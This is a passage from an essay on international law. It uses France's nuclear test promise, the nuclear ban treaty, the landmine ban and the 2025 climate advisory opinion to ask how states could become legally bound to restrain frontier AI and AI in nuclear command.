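A unilateral declaration can bind a state without general practice or *opinio juris*. France's duty came from its own statements, so it did not matter how many other states tested or what they thought the law was. The International Court of Justice said that France's refusal to recognise any rule against its tests did not affect the legal consequences of those statements. For the same reason, the promise bound only France. China continued testing in the atmosphere until 16 October 1980, and Australia could not have cited the French promise against it.

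China made a similar promise in March 1986, when its premier, Zhao Ziyang, said that the country had not tested in the atmosphere for years and would not do so again. His statement was public, unqualified and made as head of government, so it probably also meets the 1974 standard.

A promise also covers only what its terms say. France exploded more than a hundred devices under its Polynesian atolls between 1975 and 1996. When France announced a final series in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to return to the 1974 case. The judges refused by twelve votes to three, because that case had concerned atmospheric tests. A promise is not necessarily permanent either. The 1974 judges said only that France had not kept an "arbitrary power of reconsideration", so a government with a good reason may be able to withdraw.

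Since those promises, customary law may have come to forbid atmospheric tests as well. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states are parties to the 1963 treaty. France and China stopped without joining, so the treaty cannot explain their restraint. North Korea, the other non-party, has tested only underground, although its foreign minister raised the possibility of a test over the Pacific in 2017. It is harder to show *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires this restraint, because France denied any legal duty and both France and China could test underground instead. A court today would probably find that custom forbids atmospheric tests, but in a case against France or China it would be simpler to rely on their leaders' statements.

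A leading AI state could bind itself in the same way. If an American president publicly declared that the United States would never let an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon, the country would be legally bound to every other state to keep that promise, even without a treaty or a customary rule. Presidents Biden and Xi came fairly close in November 2024, when they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But their statement was vaguer than an announcement that a series of tests will be the last, and a court that read it narrowly would probably not find a promise in it. An AI company's pledge would not create such an obligation, because a company does not speak for a state.

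France also made its promise under unusual conditions. It had an acceptable substitute for the tests it gave up and was facing a lawsuit. Australia could sue because a 1928 treaty arguably gave the Court jurisdiction over France, and France denounced that treaty in January 1974 while the case was pending. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, so a state harmed by one of their AI systems could not usually sue either country there.

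### Why the resolutions against nuclear weapons fell short

The General Assembly declared in 1961, by 55 votes to 20 with 26 abstentions, that using nuclear weapons was contrary to the UN Charter. It adopted similar resolutions for decades, and in December 1994 it asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

The judges found no treaty that banned the weapons everywhere, so they considered whether custom did. No state had used a nuclear weapon since 1945. States that wanted a ban argued that fifty years of restraint showed a sense of legal duty. The nuclear-armed states and several allies replied that they had kept the weapons to deter attacks by threatening to use them, and that the circumstances for using them had fortunately not arisen. The judges accepted that governments were deeply divided over what the restraint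 meant, and could not treat it as evidence of a duty when some of the states practising it said they remained free to use the weapons.

The judges agreed that a series of resolutions can show a conviction developing over time, but several of the resolutions before them had passed with substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. The resolutions showed deep concern about nuclear weapons but did not establish *opinio juris*. The International Court of Justice (1996) described the obstacle as a tension between "the nascent opinio juris" and a "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence".

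In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice found, by eleven votes to three, no comprehensive and universal ban on nuclear weapons as such. The judges split seven to seven on the main conclusion, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, decided it with his casting vote. The conclusion was that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of war, but that the court could not say whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

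Three of the seven judges who voted against, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, did so because they thought the use of nuclear weapons unlawful in every case. Despite the even split, then, ten of the fourteen judges considered it at least generally unlawful. But they relied mainly on existing rules, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and the campaign for a specific new prohibition had failed.

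Shi Jiuyong, the Chinese judge, voted with Bedjaoui but objected to the weight the opinion gave to deterrence. He wrote that the law should regulate the policy of deterrence instead of giving way to it. The states that practised it were important and powerful, he added, but they were a small part of a community of some 185 states built on sovereign equality. Shi's argument is attractive as a principle but less convincing as an account of customary law, which has to come partly from what states do. The states he wanted to discount were the only ones with nuclear weapons to use or withhold.

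The judges also held unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude those negotiations. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 bombs, sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to do so. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, so only the cases against them went ahead. The judges dismissed all three in 2016 because they found that no legal dispute had existed between the parties before the Marshall Islands sued. They split eight to eight in the British case, and another casting vote decided it.

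General Assembly majorities remain large, but it is still uncertain what they prove. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *我が国核兵器廃絶のための決議案の国連総会本会議での採択* (2026), the General Assembly adopted a Japanese resolution on working towards a world without nuclear weapons on 3 December 2026 by 148 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions. Japan depends on American nuclear weapons for its defence. If Japan can reconcile the resolution with that policy, a vote for it is weak evidence that a government thinks nuclear weapons illegal.

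### A ban treaty without the armed states

Frustrated with the pace of disarmament, a group of non-nuclear states started negotiating a ban in 2017. North Korea had voted in committee for the talks, but no nuclear-armed state took part. The conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member present, voted against, and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force in January 2021.

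The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) bars its parties from making, testing, owning, storing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. According to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), it has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified. The General Assembly's president correctly described the total of 101 as a majority of the world's countries, but the parties alone are fewer than two-fifths, and until they ratify, signatories are obliged only not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Growth has slowed. A year earlier, the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) counted 74 parties and 99 states in all. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) finds that the treaty fell behind the other main treaties on weapons of mass destruction about three and a half years after it opened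 for signature.

In October 2018 Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States issued a joint statement opposing the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They said that it would not bind them, that it set no new standards or norms, and that they did not accept any claim that it contributed to customary international law. India and Pakistan also rejected the claim about customary law when the treaty entered into force. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have thus rejected in advance an argument that a future court might use against them. Governments seldom bother to deny that a treaty they will never join can affect them, so these states had evidently learned from the history of customary law.

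The five also argued that the ban ignored the security reasons for keeping nuclear weapons and could weaken the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most states have given up the right to acquire them. They considered the ban's verification provisions inadequate. The text of the ban, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), leaves the parties to designate an international authority to negotiate and verify the elimination of a nuclear programme. Supporters reply that the NPT also obliges its parties to pursue disarmament, and that the armed states have neglected this obligation.

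The ban treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Its parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration attacks "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" and calls on all other states to join the treaty.

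The parties also addressed AI. *核兵器は人類の脅威 なくす決意新たに* (洞口, 2026), an article in the Japanese newspaper *Akahata*, describes a passage warning that AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems increases the danger. The passage asks the armed states to ensure adequate and effective human control, so that they never leave a decision on nuclear use to AI. This request creates no duty, but a nuclear-armed government that answered it with a clear public promise would bind itself, on the reasoning of 1974.

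The declaration is evidence of what the treaty's parties think, which was already clear, but it adds little about the views of other states. The treaty's preamble states that any use of nuclear weapons, by any state, would be contrary to the law of armed conflict. This goes further than the 1996 opinion, which left open whether use in extreme self-defence could be lawful. But the preamble's claim concerns use, and the parties have a much weaker basis for saying that customary law already forbids other states to possess the weapons.

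### What the ban has changed so far

Even if the treaty's ban never becomes customary international law, campaigners expect the treaty to make nuclear weapons disreputable, so that banks stop financing the manufacturers and voters in allied countries turn against relying on American weapons.

The treaty may have influenced some investors. The Dutch pension fund ABP announced in January 2018, six months after the treaty's adoption, that it would sell its holdings in nuclear weapons producers, and cited changes in society "also at an international level". But Norway's government pension fund had already been excluding such companies for more than a decade, so some investors acted without a treaty. The manufacturers sell to governments, which are still buying. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), the number of warheads available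 for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, to more than 9,700.

The best evidence of stigma is the G20 leaders' declaration from Bali in November 2022, which calls the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The United States, China, Russia, India, Britain and France all accepted it. The ban treaty's parties had condemned nuclear threats in similar terms that June, but Russia's threats during its invasion of Ukraine probably explain the G20 language better than the treaty does. Two years later, Russia widened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons.

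Allied policy has mostly moved the other way. No member of NATO has joined the treaty, and neither have Japan, South Korea or Australia. Germany, Norway and Belgium sent observers to the parties' meeting in 2023 but not to the next one, in March 2025. The Arms Control Association notes that Japan stayed away from the 2025 meeting despite strong pressure at home, after an organisation of Japanese atomic bomb survivors had won the Nobel Peace Prize. Japan stayed away again in 2026. The total number of observer states rose from 31 to 46 between the 2023 and 2025 meetings, but Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counts 42 countries that are giving nuclear weapons a larger role in their defence.

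Relations among the armed states have deteriorated as well. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The NPT's review conference ended that spring without agreement for the third time in a row. According to the news agency IPS, even the conference's draft outcome mentioned the ban treaty only a few times.

President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear weapons tests on an equal basis with other countries. Days later, his energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. By then, no country had announced a nuclear explosion since North Korea's in September 2017. The 2017 ban treaty explains little of this restraint, which began in the 1990s for the five oldest nuclear powers. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but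 never ratified it, and that treaty, which would also forbid underground explosions, is still not in force. An American underground explosion would breach neither the 1963 treaty nor the 2017 one. The strongest legal objection would probably be the interim duty that comes with the 1996 signature.

### One objector and nine

If one nuclear power opposed the ban while the other eight accepted it as law, a customary rule could form, and the objector would at most be exempt from it. The armed states have followed Green's criteria for such an exemption by objecting openly and repeatedly, starting before any rule had formed. But they probably do not need the exemption, because their joint opposition prevents the rule from forming.

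This holds on either reading of "specially affected". If only possession counts, all the specially affected states are outside the treaty, and most have expressly denied that it makes custom. If exposure counts too, the group also includes countries such as Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested and which has joined the ban. That might satisfy Heller's majority rule. But about thirty more states rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. With the nine armed states, that makes roughly forty objectors, so the International Law Commission's condition that no "significant number of States" object would be hard to meet.

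If a court found a customary ban on possession anyway, every state that had objected from the start would claim the exemption, and the rule would bind only the remaining states, most of which have already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. It would still have some use, because a state can withdraw from the NPT, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003, but not from custom. The ban would constrain the next country that wanted a bomb, much as a testing rule for frontier models might constrain only the next country to host a developer.

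The nuclear powers' joint opposition to the ban lasts only while the group holds together, and any member can leave. South Africa built nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the ban treaty, and its ambassador presided over the 2026 review conference. If Britain did the same, the remaining eight could probably still block a customary rule, but they could no longer say that every state with nuclear weapons rejects the ban. AI has only two leading states, so a change of position by one would matter more. If China accepted a rule on frontier models as law and the United States refused, the United States would be much closer to being a lone objector than any nuclear power is today.

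The allies might still side with Washington. Japan, South Korea and most NATO members own no nuclear weapons, but they oppose the ban because their security depends on a country that does. Governments that run their public services on American or Chinese models, or buy the chips for their own, could face similar pressure when they decide whether a restriction on those models is law.

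## Landmines: a treaty that changed the conduct of states outside it

Campaigners who hoped to make nuclear weapons disreputable were copying the success of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. It forbids antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined. Production and trade still fell, including in countries outside the treaty, and the United States followed most of its terms for more than two decades.

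### Leaving a forum that worked by consensus

By the early 1990s, mines from past wars were killing and maiming people, most of them civilians, in Cambodia, Angola, Afghanistan and dozens of other countries. Governments first took the problem to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons and has a protocol on mines. Its parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. Their talks ended in May 1996 with a tighter protocol but no ban. Armies could still lay antipersonnel mines that mine detectors could find, and mines scattered from aircraft or guns had to destroy or disable themselves after a time. States could delay some of these duties for up to nine years.

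Canada then convened the governments that wanted more, and about fifty met in Ottawa in October 1996. At the end, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. The United States preferred to take the subject to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also works by consensus and never began negotiating on it.

Axworthy's process removed the veto. Governments had to endorse the aim of a total ban before they could take part fully, and at the final conference, in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could adopt the text. The United States joined late and asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, and a definition that would spare the antipersonnel mines it packs together with anti-vehicle mines. The other delegations refused, the Americans gave up, and the conference adopted the treaty the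 next day. In December 122 states signed it. The treaty bans the use, production, storage and transfer of the mines and allows no reservations.

In the early paper *Authority in the Breach*, the political scientist Adam Bower writes that the sponsors thought a strict treaty that some states stayed out of would do more for a global norm than a weak one that every state signed. The seabed negotiators of 1994 made the opposite choice and rewrote their treaty to bring in the industrial states.

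Critics disliked the process as much as the treaty. *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, calls the process an attempt to undermine democratic states in favour of unaccountable campaign groups. That is hard to reconcile with a treaty that governments negotiated, signed and ratified. The paper's complaint about verification is stronger, because the treaty relies mostly on members' own reports, which give little reassurance to a state worried about a hostile neighbour. Some governments now want to move negotiations on autonomous weapons out of the CCW, as governments did with landmines.

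### How pressure reaches a state that has not joined

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink used the mine ban as an example in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the standard account of how norms spread between states. In their model, campaigners first persuade governments one at a time. Once about a third of states have adopted the norm, a "cascade" begins, and others follow quickly with much less persuasion, because their leaders want approval at home and abroad and do not want their country to look like an outlier. Eventually people take the norm for granted. By May 1997, 60 governments, close to a third of the total, had backed the mine ban, and twice as many signed the treaty seven months later.

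Finnemore and Sikkink add that the early supporters must include some "critical states", without which the norm could not achieve its purpose. For landmines these were the producers, including Britain and France, which began to support a ban in mid-1997. Critical states resemble the specially affected states of customary law, except that a cascade can start while several of them still reject the norm.

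*Norms without the great powers* (Bower, 2015) found that the mine ban treaty changed the behaviour of its members and also of states outside it, including the United States. Prominent theories of international relations hold that powerful states write and enforce the rules that matter, which would make a treaty they oppose close to useless. Bower chose the mine ban as a hard test of that view because armies all over the world had used landmines.

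Bower proposes that a treaty influences states outside it through social pressure, because states share expectations about how a respectable government behaves. Once most governments have called a weapon unacceptable, a government that keeps it has to explain itself at the UN, to allies whose soldiers may no longer help to lay mines, and to its own legislators. If it wants others to see it as law-abiding, it can make its position easier to defend by making concessions. This pressure can work without a legal duty, but only on a government that cares what the others think.

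According to E-International Relations' *Review* of Bower's 2017 book of the same main title, a number of non-parties have partly adopted the norm and support an eventual complete ban. Bower also warns that some of them shelter behind alternative legal arrangements that still permit certain uses of the mines. The CCW protocol is the obvious example. The book's second case is the International Criminal Court, which the United States, Russia, China and India have also not joined.

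### Use, production, trade and stocks

The main source of figures is Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition that pressed for the treaty. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 parties to the treaty and 31 states outside it. It listed 12 countries as producers, down from more than fifty. Trade has shrunk further than production. Human Rights Watch (2024), which helped found the campaign, described a "virtual end to transfers" and the destruction of more than 55 million mines.

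Shame explains only part of the fall in the landmine trade. When most of the world's governments stopped buying mines, exporters outside the treaty lost their customers, so a moratorium on exports cost them little.

Estimates of the stocks held by states outside the treaty have dropped from about 160 million mines in 1999 to probably fewer than 50 million, but the drop overstates how many mines were destroyed. Outside estimates once put China's stock alone at 110 million, while a Chinese official said in 2014 that it was no more than five million. Nobody knows how much of the difference China destroyed and how much never existed. Russia probably still has more than 26 million mines.

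Use of antipersonnel mines has been rising. Landmine Monitor's 2025 edition reported extensive use by two non-parties, Myanmar and Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020 and about twice the 2013 low, and that new use, production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines contributed to the total. Because the total includes victims of unexploded ordnance, as ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) notes, it partly reflects how much war there has been.

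### American policy from Clinton to Trump

The United States is Bower's most important case because it has publicly moved both towards the ban and away from it. Congress halted exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992. President Clinton called for their eventual elimination at the UN in 1994, and after Oslo he set 2006 as a date for joining the treaty if the Pentagon had found alternatives. President George W. Bush dropped that aim in 2004 but promised to give up "persistent" mines, which can stay live for decades.

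President Obama went furthest. In June 2014 he ended landmine production and acquisition. According to the legal website Just Security, his administration said it was "diligently" pursuing solutions that would "ultimately" allow the country to join the treaty. In September it gave up using the mines anywhere except the Korean peninsula. It also pledged not to help other countries do what the treaty forbids, except in Korea, according to the Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines*.

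The United States rejected the mine ban treaty but adopted nearly all of it, over the objections of its own military. Bower, in *Entrapping Gulliver*, attributes this to what political scientists call rhetorical entrapment. For about 25 years, campaigners and sympathetic politicians in Washington confronted officials with evidence of the harm mines do and of the gap between what the United States said and what it did. Successive administrations tried to soften the criticism by giving ground gradually. Because Clinton had called for the elimination of mines, later officials had to explain why they were still in the arsenal. Bush defended the newer mines by arguing that they switch themselves off, which accepts that harm to civilians is what counts.

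US conduct supports Bower up to a point. *The Work of the Mine Ban Treaty Is Unfinished* (2024), published by CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, finds that the United States followed most of the treaty's terms across five administrations. It had not used antipersonnel mines since 1991, apart from one incident in Afghanistan, and had not made or exported any since 1997. It stayed out of the treaty mainly because the Defense Department said it needed mines to defend South Korea.

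In January 2020 the first Trump administration lifted the geographic limits on landmine use and let senior commanders authorise self-destructing mines in "exceptional circumstances". Asked what those were, a Defense Department official replied that war is exceptional. *Undermining Norms*, which Bower co-wrote, acknowledges that Bower had predicted the administration would leave Obama's policy alone because mines had become so marginal to American training and planning. It nevertheless argues that the norm had endured in American policy.

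President Biden restored the limits in June 2022, again with an exception for Korea (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy*, 2024). In November 2024 he approved a shipment of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said the Ukrainians needed something to slow the Russians down (Mutalov, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*, 2024). The shipment ended a 32-year pause on exports, even though Biden had brought American policy closer to the treaty than it had been since Obama.

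On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed the policy again. The memorandum from the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, rescinded Biden's rules, set an interim policy and ordered a new one within 90 days. Commanders may use mines anywhere, and the department may destroy only stock that is broken or unsafe. But the interim policy keeps Bush's promise to give up persistent mines by requiring that every mine be built to destroy itself within 30 days and to deactivate if that fails.

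The memorandum divides the restrictions into duties under the amended CCW protocol, which the United States has ratified, and limits that the department "maintains or establishes" itself, including the 30-day rule and the refusal to use persistent mines. It presents the second group as going beyond what the law requires, so it is hard to see how a lawyer could cite American restraint as evidence of *opinio juris*.

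Reports of American mines in Iran came three months later. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) cites photographs and media accounts suggesting that US forces dropped anti-vehicle mines in or near populated areas in March 2026. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, but the bombs that carry them normally hold antipersonnel mines too. Nobody reported any of those, and The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) raises the possibility that US forces had removed them to reduce harm to civilians. That is only a guess for now, but if it is right, it would be good evidence that the norm still influences commanders who are free to ignore it.

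### Was the weapon cheap to give up?

Realists, who explain state conduct by power and security, argue more simply that the United States gave up antipersonnel mines because it had little use for them, and then took credit for doing so. Good Authority's *The Trump administration approved the U.S. use of land mines* (2020), an article by political scientists, cites a 1996 Red Cross study which found that the mines generally had little or no effect on the outcome of wars. It adds that American commanders in the 1991 Gulf War were reluctant to use them for fear of killing their own troops.

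Campaigners relied on the same study to argue that mines were useless. The more convincing that argument was, the less social pressure is needed to explain their success.

Bower can answer that the Pentagon acted as if mines had value, since it defended them for decades and its objections kept two sympathetic presidents out of the treaty. A gradual loss of military interest would also not explain why states gave up production and exports at much the same time, just after a treaty campaign. But both accounts predict restraint as long as mines are of little use, so restraint in those years does not show which account is right. Their predictions differ when a government starts to think that it needs the weapon.

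### Russia's neighbours leave

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and laid mines on a very large scale. In 2023 its minefields, which contained both antipersonnel and anti-vehicle mines, helped to stop a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that Russian forces were dropping antipersonnel mines from drones around Kherson. Russia's conduct is weak evidence against Bower, because Russia had used mines in Chechnya after 1997 and had never moved far towards the ban. But it does show that the mechanism has little influence on a government already prepared to accept the consequences of an invasion.

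The departures from the treaty matter more, because these states had accepted the ban as law. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, counts this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five states border Russia or its ally Belarus and cited the invasion of Ukraine. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines. Realists would expect this, since the states that felt most threatened left first.

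On the other hand, only five states left the treaty. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed, and its foreign minister argued that withdrawals weaken the stigma against landmines for armies everywhere. The states that left followed the treaty's procedure, including six months' notice, and promised to keep protecting civilians under the law of war. Their care in leaving suggests that they did not consider the norm meaningless.

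Ukraine could not leave the treaty because, under article 20, a withdrawal does not take effect while the state is engaged in an armed conflict. In July 2025 it therefore announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. The other parties met in Geneva that December and rejected the move in their final report, which, as Abramson recounts, affirmed that the treaty does not allow a state to suspend its obligations. Human Rights Watch has found signs that Ukraine was using and producing antipersonnel mines, and Ukraine had already accepted the American ones.

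It is hard to blame a country for wanting a weapon that its invader uses freely. But the drafters anticipated this case and wrote article 20 to keep the ban from lapsing when a member went to war, because a ban that lapsed then would have been worth very little.

### Has the ban become custom?

The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary humanitarian law concluded that the ban on antipersonnel mines had not become customary law. Too many states outside the treaty maintained that they were free to use the mines, and some had recently used them. The study did find narrower customary rules, which require armies that lay mines to take particular care to limit indiscriminate effects, record where they put the mines as far as possible, and remove or disarm them after the fighting. It also noted that almost all states, including most of those outside the treaty, had agreed to work towards eventually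 eliminating antipersonnel mines, though a government can hold that aim indefinitely while keeping several million of them.

Some scholars were more hopeful at the time, including the political scientist Richard Price, who wrote in 2004 of an emerging customary norm. More recently, *The U.S. Landmine Policy Complies with International Law*, from the Lieber Institute at the American military academy, cited the amended CCW protocol, which regulates mines without banning them. The protocol has 106 parties, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The institute has an interest in the answer, but the paper is probably right that custom does not ban the mines.

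The case that the landmine ban has become customary law is stronger than the same case for a ban on nuclear weapons. Far more states have joined the landmine treaty, and on Heller's reading the specially affected states would include Cambodia, Angola and other heavily mined countries, which are parties. Every year the UN General Assembly adopts a resolution supporting the treaty with more than 160 votes. China has usually voted for it without joining the treaty, while the United States, Russia and India have usually abstained. But the parties may be acting only on their treaty obligations, and the United States has always described its own restraint as policy rather than a legal duty.

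The withdrawals are another reason to doubt that custom bans the mines. Article 20 also provides that leaving the treaty does not affect a state's duties under other rules of international law. If custom banned the mines, the five states would still owe the same duty, and leaving would have gained them nothing. The other parties could have said so in Geneva. They told Ukraine what the law was, but in the passages that Abramson quotes about the withdrawals, they expressed "regret" and called the departures a setback.

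### Restraint that a memorandum can end

The United States changed its policy on antipersonnel mines in 2014, 2020, 2022 and 2025, not counting the shipments to Ukraine. None of these changes required a vote in Congress or notice to any other government. Finland needed a parliamentary vote and six months to leave the treaty. If the United States had joined under Obama, it could still have left under Trump, but it would have had to announce its withdrawal, wait, and stay in until any war it was already fighting had ended.

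A legal duty therefore mainly delays a state's return to a banned weapon and gives other states grounds to object. The delay matters most when fears are rising quickly, because governments tend to want a banned weapon just when article 20 holds them to the ban. Ukraine's example suggests that a state fighting for survival may not wait. Even then, the other parties could declare that Ukraine was still bound, which they could not say of the United States.

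Even without a legal duty, the treaty's influence left some effects that a change of policy cannot quickly undo. Finland had destroyed about a million mines and has to build an industry to replace them. The American military no longer plans to use persistent mines, a concession that is more than twenty years old and has survived two Trump administrations. Mines that switch themselves off also suit an army that wants to advance over the same ground later, which probably helps explain why the promise has lasted.

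A voluntary norm on AI would have less lasting effect. If a leading AI state held back an untested model because other governments disapproved, the developer would still have the model and could release it once the policy changed. The effects of limits on building data centres would last longer, because large ones take time to build. Governments also expect far more military and economic value from advanced AI than the Pentagon ever claimed for antipersonnel mines, so restraint would mean giving up more from the start.

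The time for a sponsor of AI norms to ask a reluctant state for a commitment is while restraint still requires little of it. After September 2014, American policy differed from the treaty mainly over Korea and existing stocks, and Obama had two more years in office. Joining the treaty required the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which he had no prospect of getting. A binding public promise like Giscard d'Estaing's needed only the president. The White House instead announced a policy, which his successor was free to replace.

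## Climate change: non-binding standards that give content to an existing duty

The United States could drop its limits on landmines by memorandum because it had never accepted a legal duty to keep them. Every state already has a duty under customary law to prevent significant environmental harm to others, and it cannot end that duty by changing its policy. In 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the duty to greenhouse gases and held that non-binding texts can help determine what the duty requires. If the same reasoning extends to AI, a code on model testing could help determine the obligations of a state that never signed it, even if the code never becomes customary law.

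The case began in 2019 with a group of law students at the University of the South Pacific. Vanuatu took up their idea, and in March 2023 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to ask the Court what international law requires of states on greenhouse gas emissions and what the legal consequences are if they fall short. A record 96 states spoke at the hearings. The fifteen judges gave a unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025.

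### A duty older than the climate treaties

The duty to prevent environmental harm goes back to a claim the United States brought after fumes from a smelter at Trail, Canada, damaged crops and forests across the border. In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state.

The International Court of Justice stated a broader principle in its *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had killed more than forty sailors on British warships. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. It held that no state may "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute over a factory that Uruguay had authorised on a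 river it shares with Argentina, the Court held that a state must "use all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that significantly damage another state's environment. It also held that a state must assess a project's effects beforehand if the project might do significant harm across a border.

The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) records that some governments argued that these precedents concern direct harm to a neighbour, whereas greenhouse gases from every country mix in the atmosphere. The judges replied that the court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons had already extended the duty to areas beyond any state's control. The duty also covers harm that many states cause together, even if each one's share is hard to identify. Other governments argued that the climate treaties had displaced all other rules on climate change.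 The judges found no conflict between the treaties and customary law, and no sign that the parties had meant the treaties to exclude it.

The judges treated climate change as a new situation covered by an existing rule, and did not look for separate state practice and *opinio juris* on the climate. Opponents of the opinion criticize this step, and anyone who wants to extend the duty to AI has to take the same step.

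### What due diligence requires

The duty to prevent harm is one of due diligence, meaning that a state must take the care that can reasonably be expected of it. A state that took such care is not in breach merely because harm occurred. At a minimum, a state must have laws, administrative procedures and enforcement that cover both private companies and public bodies, and it must monitor the system to keep it working.

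The more probable and serious the harm, the more care a state must take. States with more money and expertise must also do more, and the demands on a state rise as it develops. Each state must look for the scientific information it needs to judge the risk, and the judges expect it to use any readily available technology that can address that risk. It may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore plausible signs of danger. It must assess risks in advance, and sometimes notify and consult other states. The judges called the standard for the climate "stringent".

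A state is responsible for its own failure to regulate companies' emissions, so the companies' conduct need not be treated as the state's. The judges cited the court's 1980 ruling on the Tehran embassy, which held Iran responsible for failing to protect the staff from the militants.

To decide how much care is due, the judges look at current standards, which "may arise from binding and non-binding norms". Besides treaties and custom, they mention certain decisions of the conferences of the parties (the regular meetings of a treaty's member states) and "recommended technical norms and practices, as appropriate". The words "as appropriate" give a later court wide discretion to disregard a particular text.

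Conference decisions can also bind the treaty's parties if the treaty provides for it, and they can express an agreement about what the treaty means. They can be evidence of custom, but only if they reflect state practice and *opinio juris*, which a court has to check case by case. It is much easier to use a text as a measure of care, because nobody has to show that the governments behind it thought it was law. *The Positive Obligation to Prevent Climate Harm* (2023) had argued similarly two years earlier that the climate treaties' loose wording makes it hard to prove a specific duty to cut emissions, but that their provisions, including soft ones, inform the standard of care.

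### States outside the climate treaties

The judges said that customary obligations are the same for all states, whichever treaties they have joined. A state that complies fully and in good faith with the three main climate treaties probably meets most of its customary duties, though not automatically. A non-party can meet its customary duties by cooperating with the parties to an equivalent degree. If it does not, it bears "the full burden of demonstrating" that its own policies satisfy custom.

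A treaty still cannot bind a state without its consent. But the treaty becomes the standard of comparison, and a state that rejects it has to show that its own approach is good enough, even though the state alleging a breach normally has to prove it.

The United States is the most obvious state in this position. It never joined the Kyoto Protocol, and the Trump administration has taken it out of the Paris Agreement, as Volcovici (2026) reports in *UN backs world court climate opinion; U.S. among few to oppose*.

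### How governments responded

On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*. The resolution calls the opinion "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" and urges states to comply with their obligations "as identified by the Court". It also asks the secretary-general to report on ways to improve compliance.

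The United States tried to stop the resolution, as Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change* (2026) reports, and voted against it along with Russia, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Israel, Belarus, Liberia and Yemen. According to UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, the American delegate called a duty to prevent harm to the global climate as a whole "a legally wrong conclusion" that would interfere with each state's control of its energy policy, and said that the climate treaties were the only source of climate obligations. Since the United States has left the Paris Agreement, this view would leave it with very few such obligations. But she did not dispute the older duty to prevent harm to neighbouring states, which the United States had itself relied on in the smelter case.

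Whether the United States can claim to be a persistent objector depends partly on when the rule formed. If the judges are right that they applied an existing rule, the objection comes decades too late. If custom on climate change was not yet fully developed, as Canada told the Assembly, the objection may be in time.

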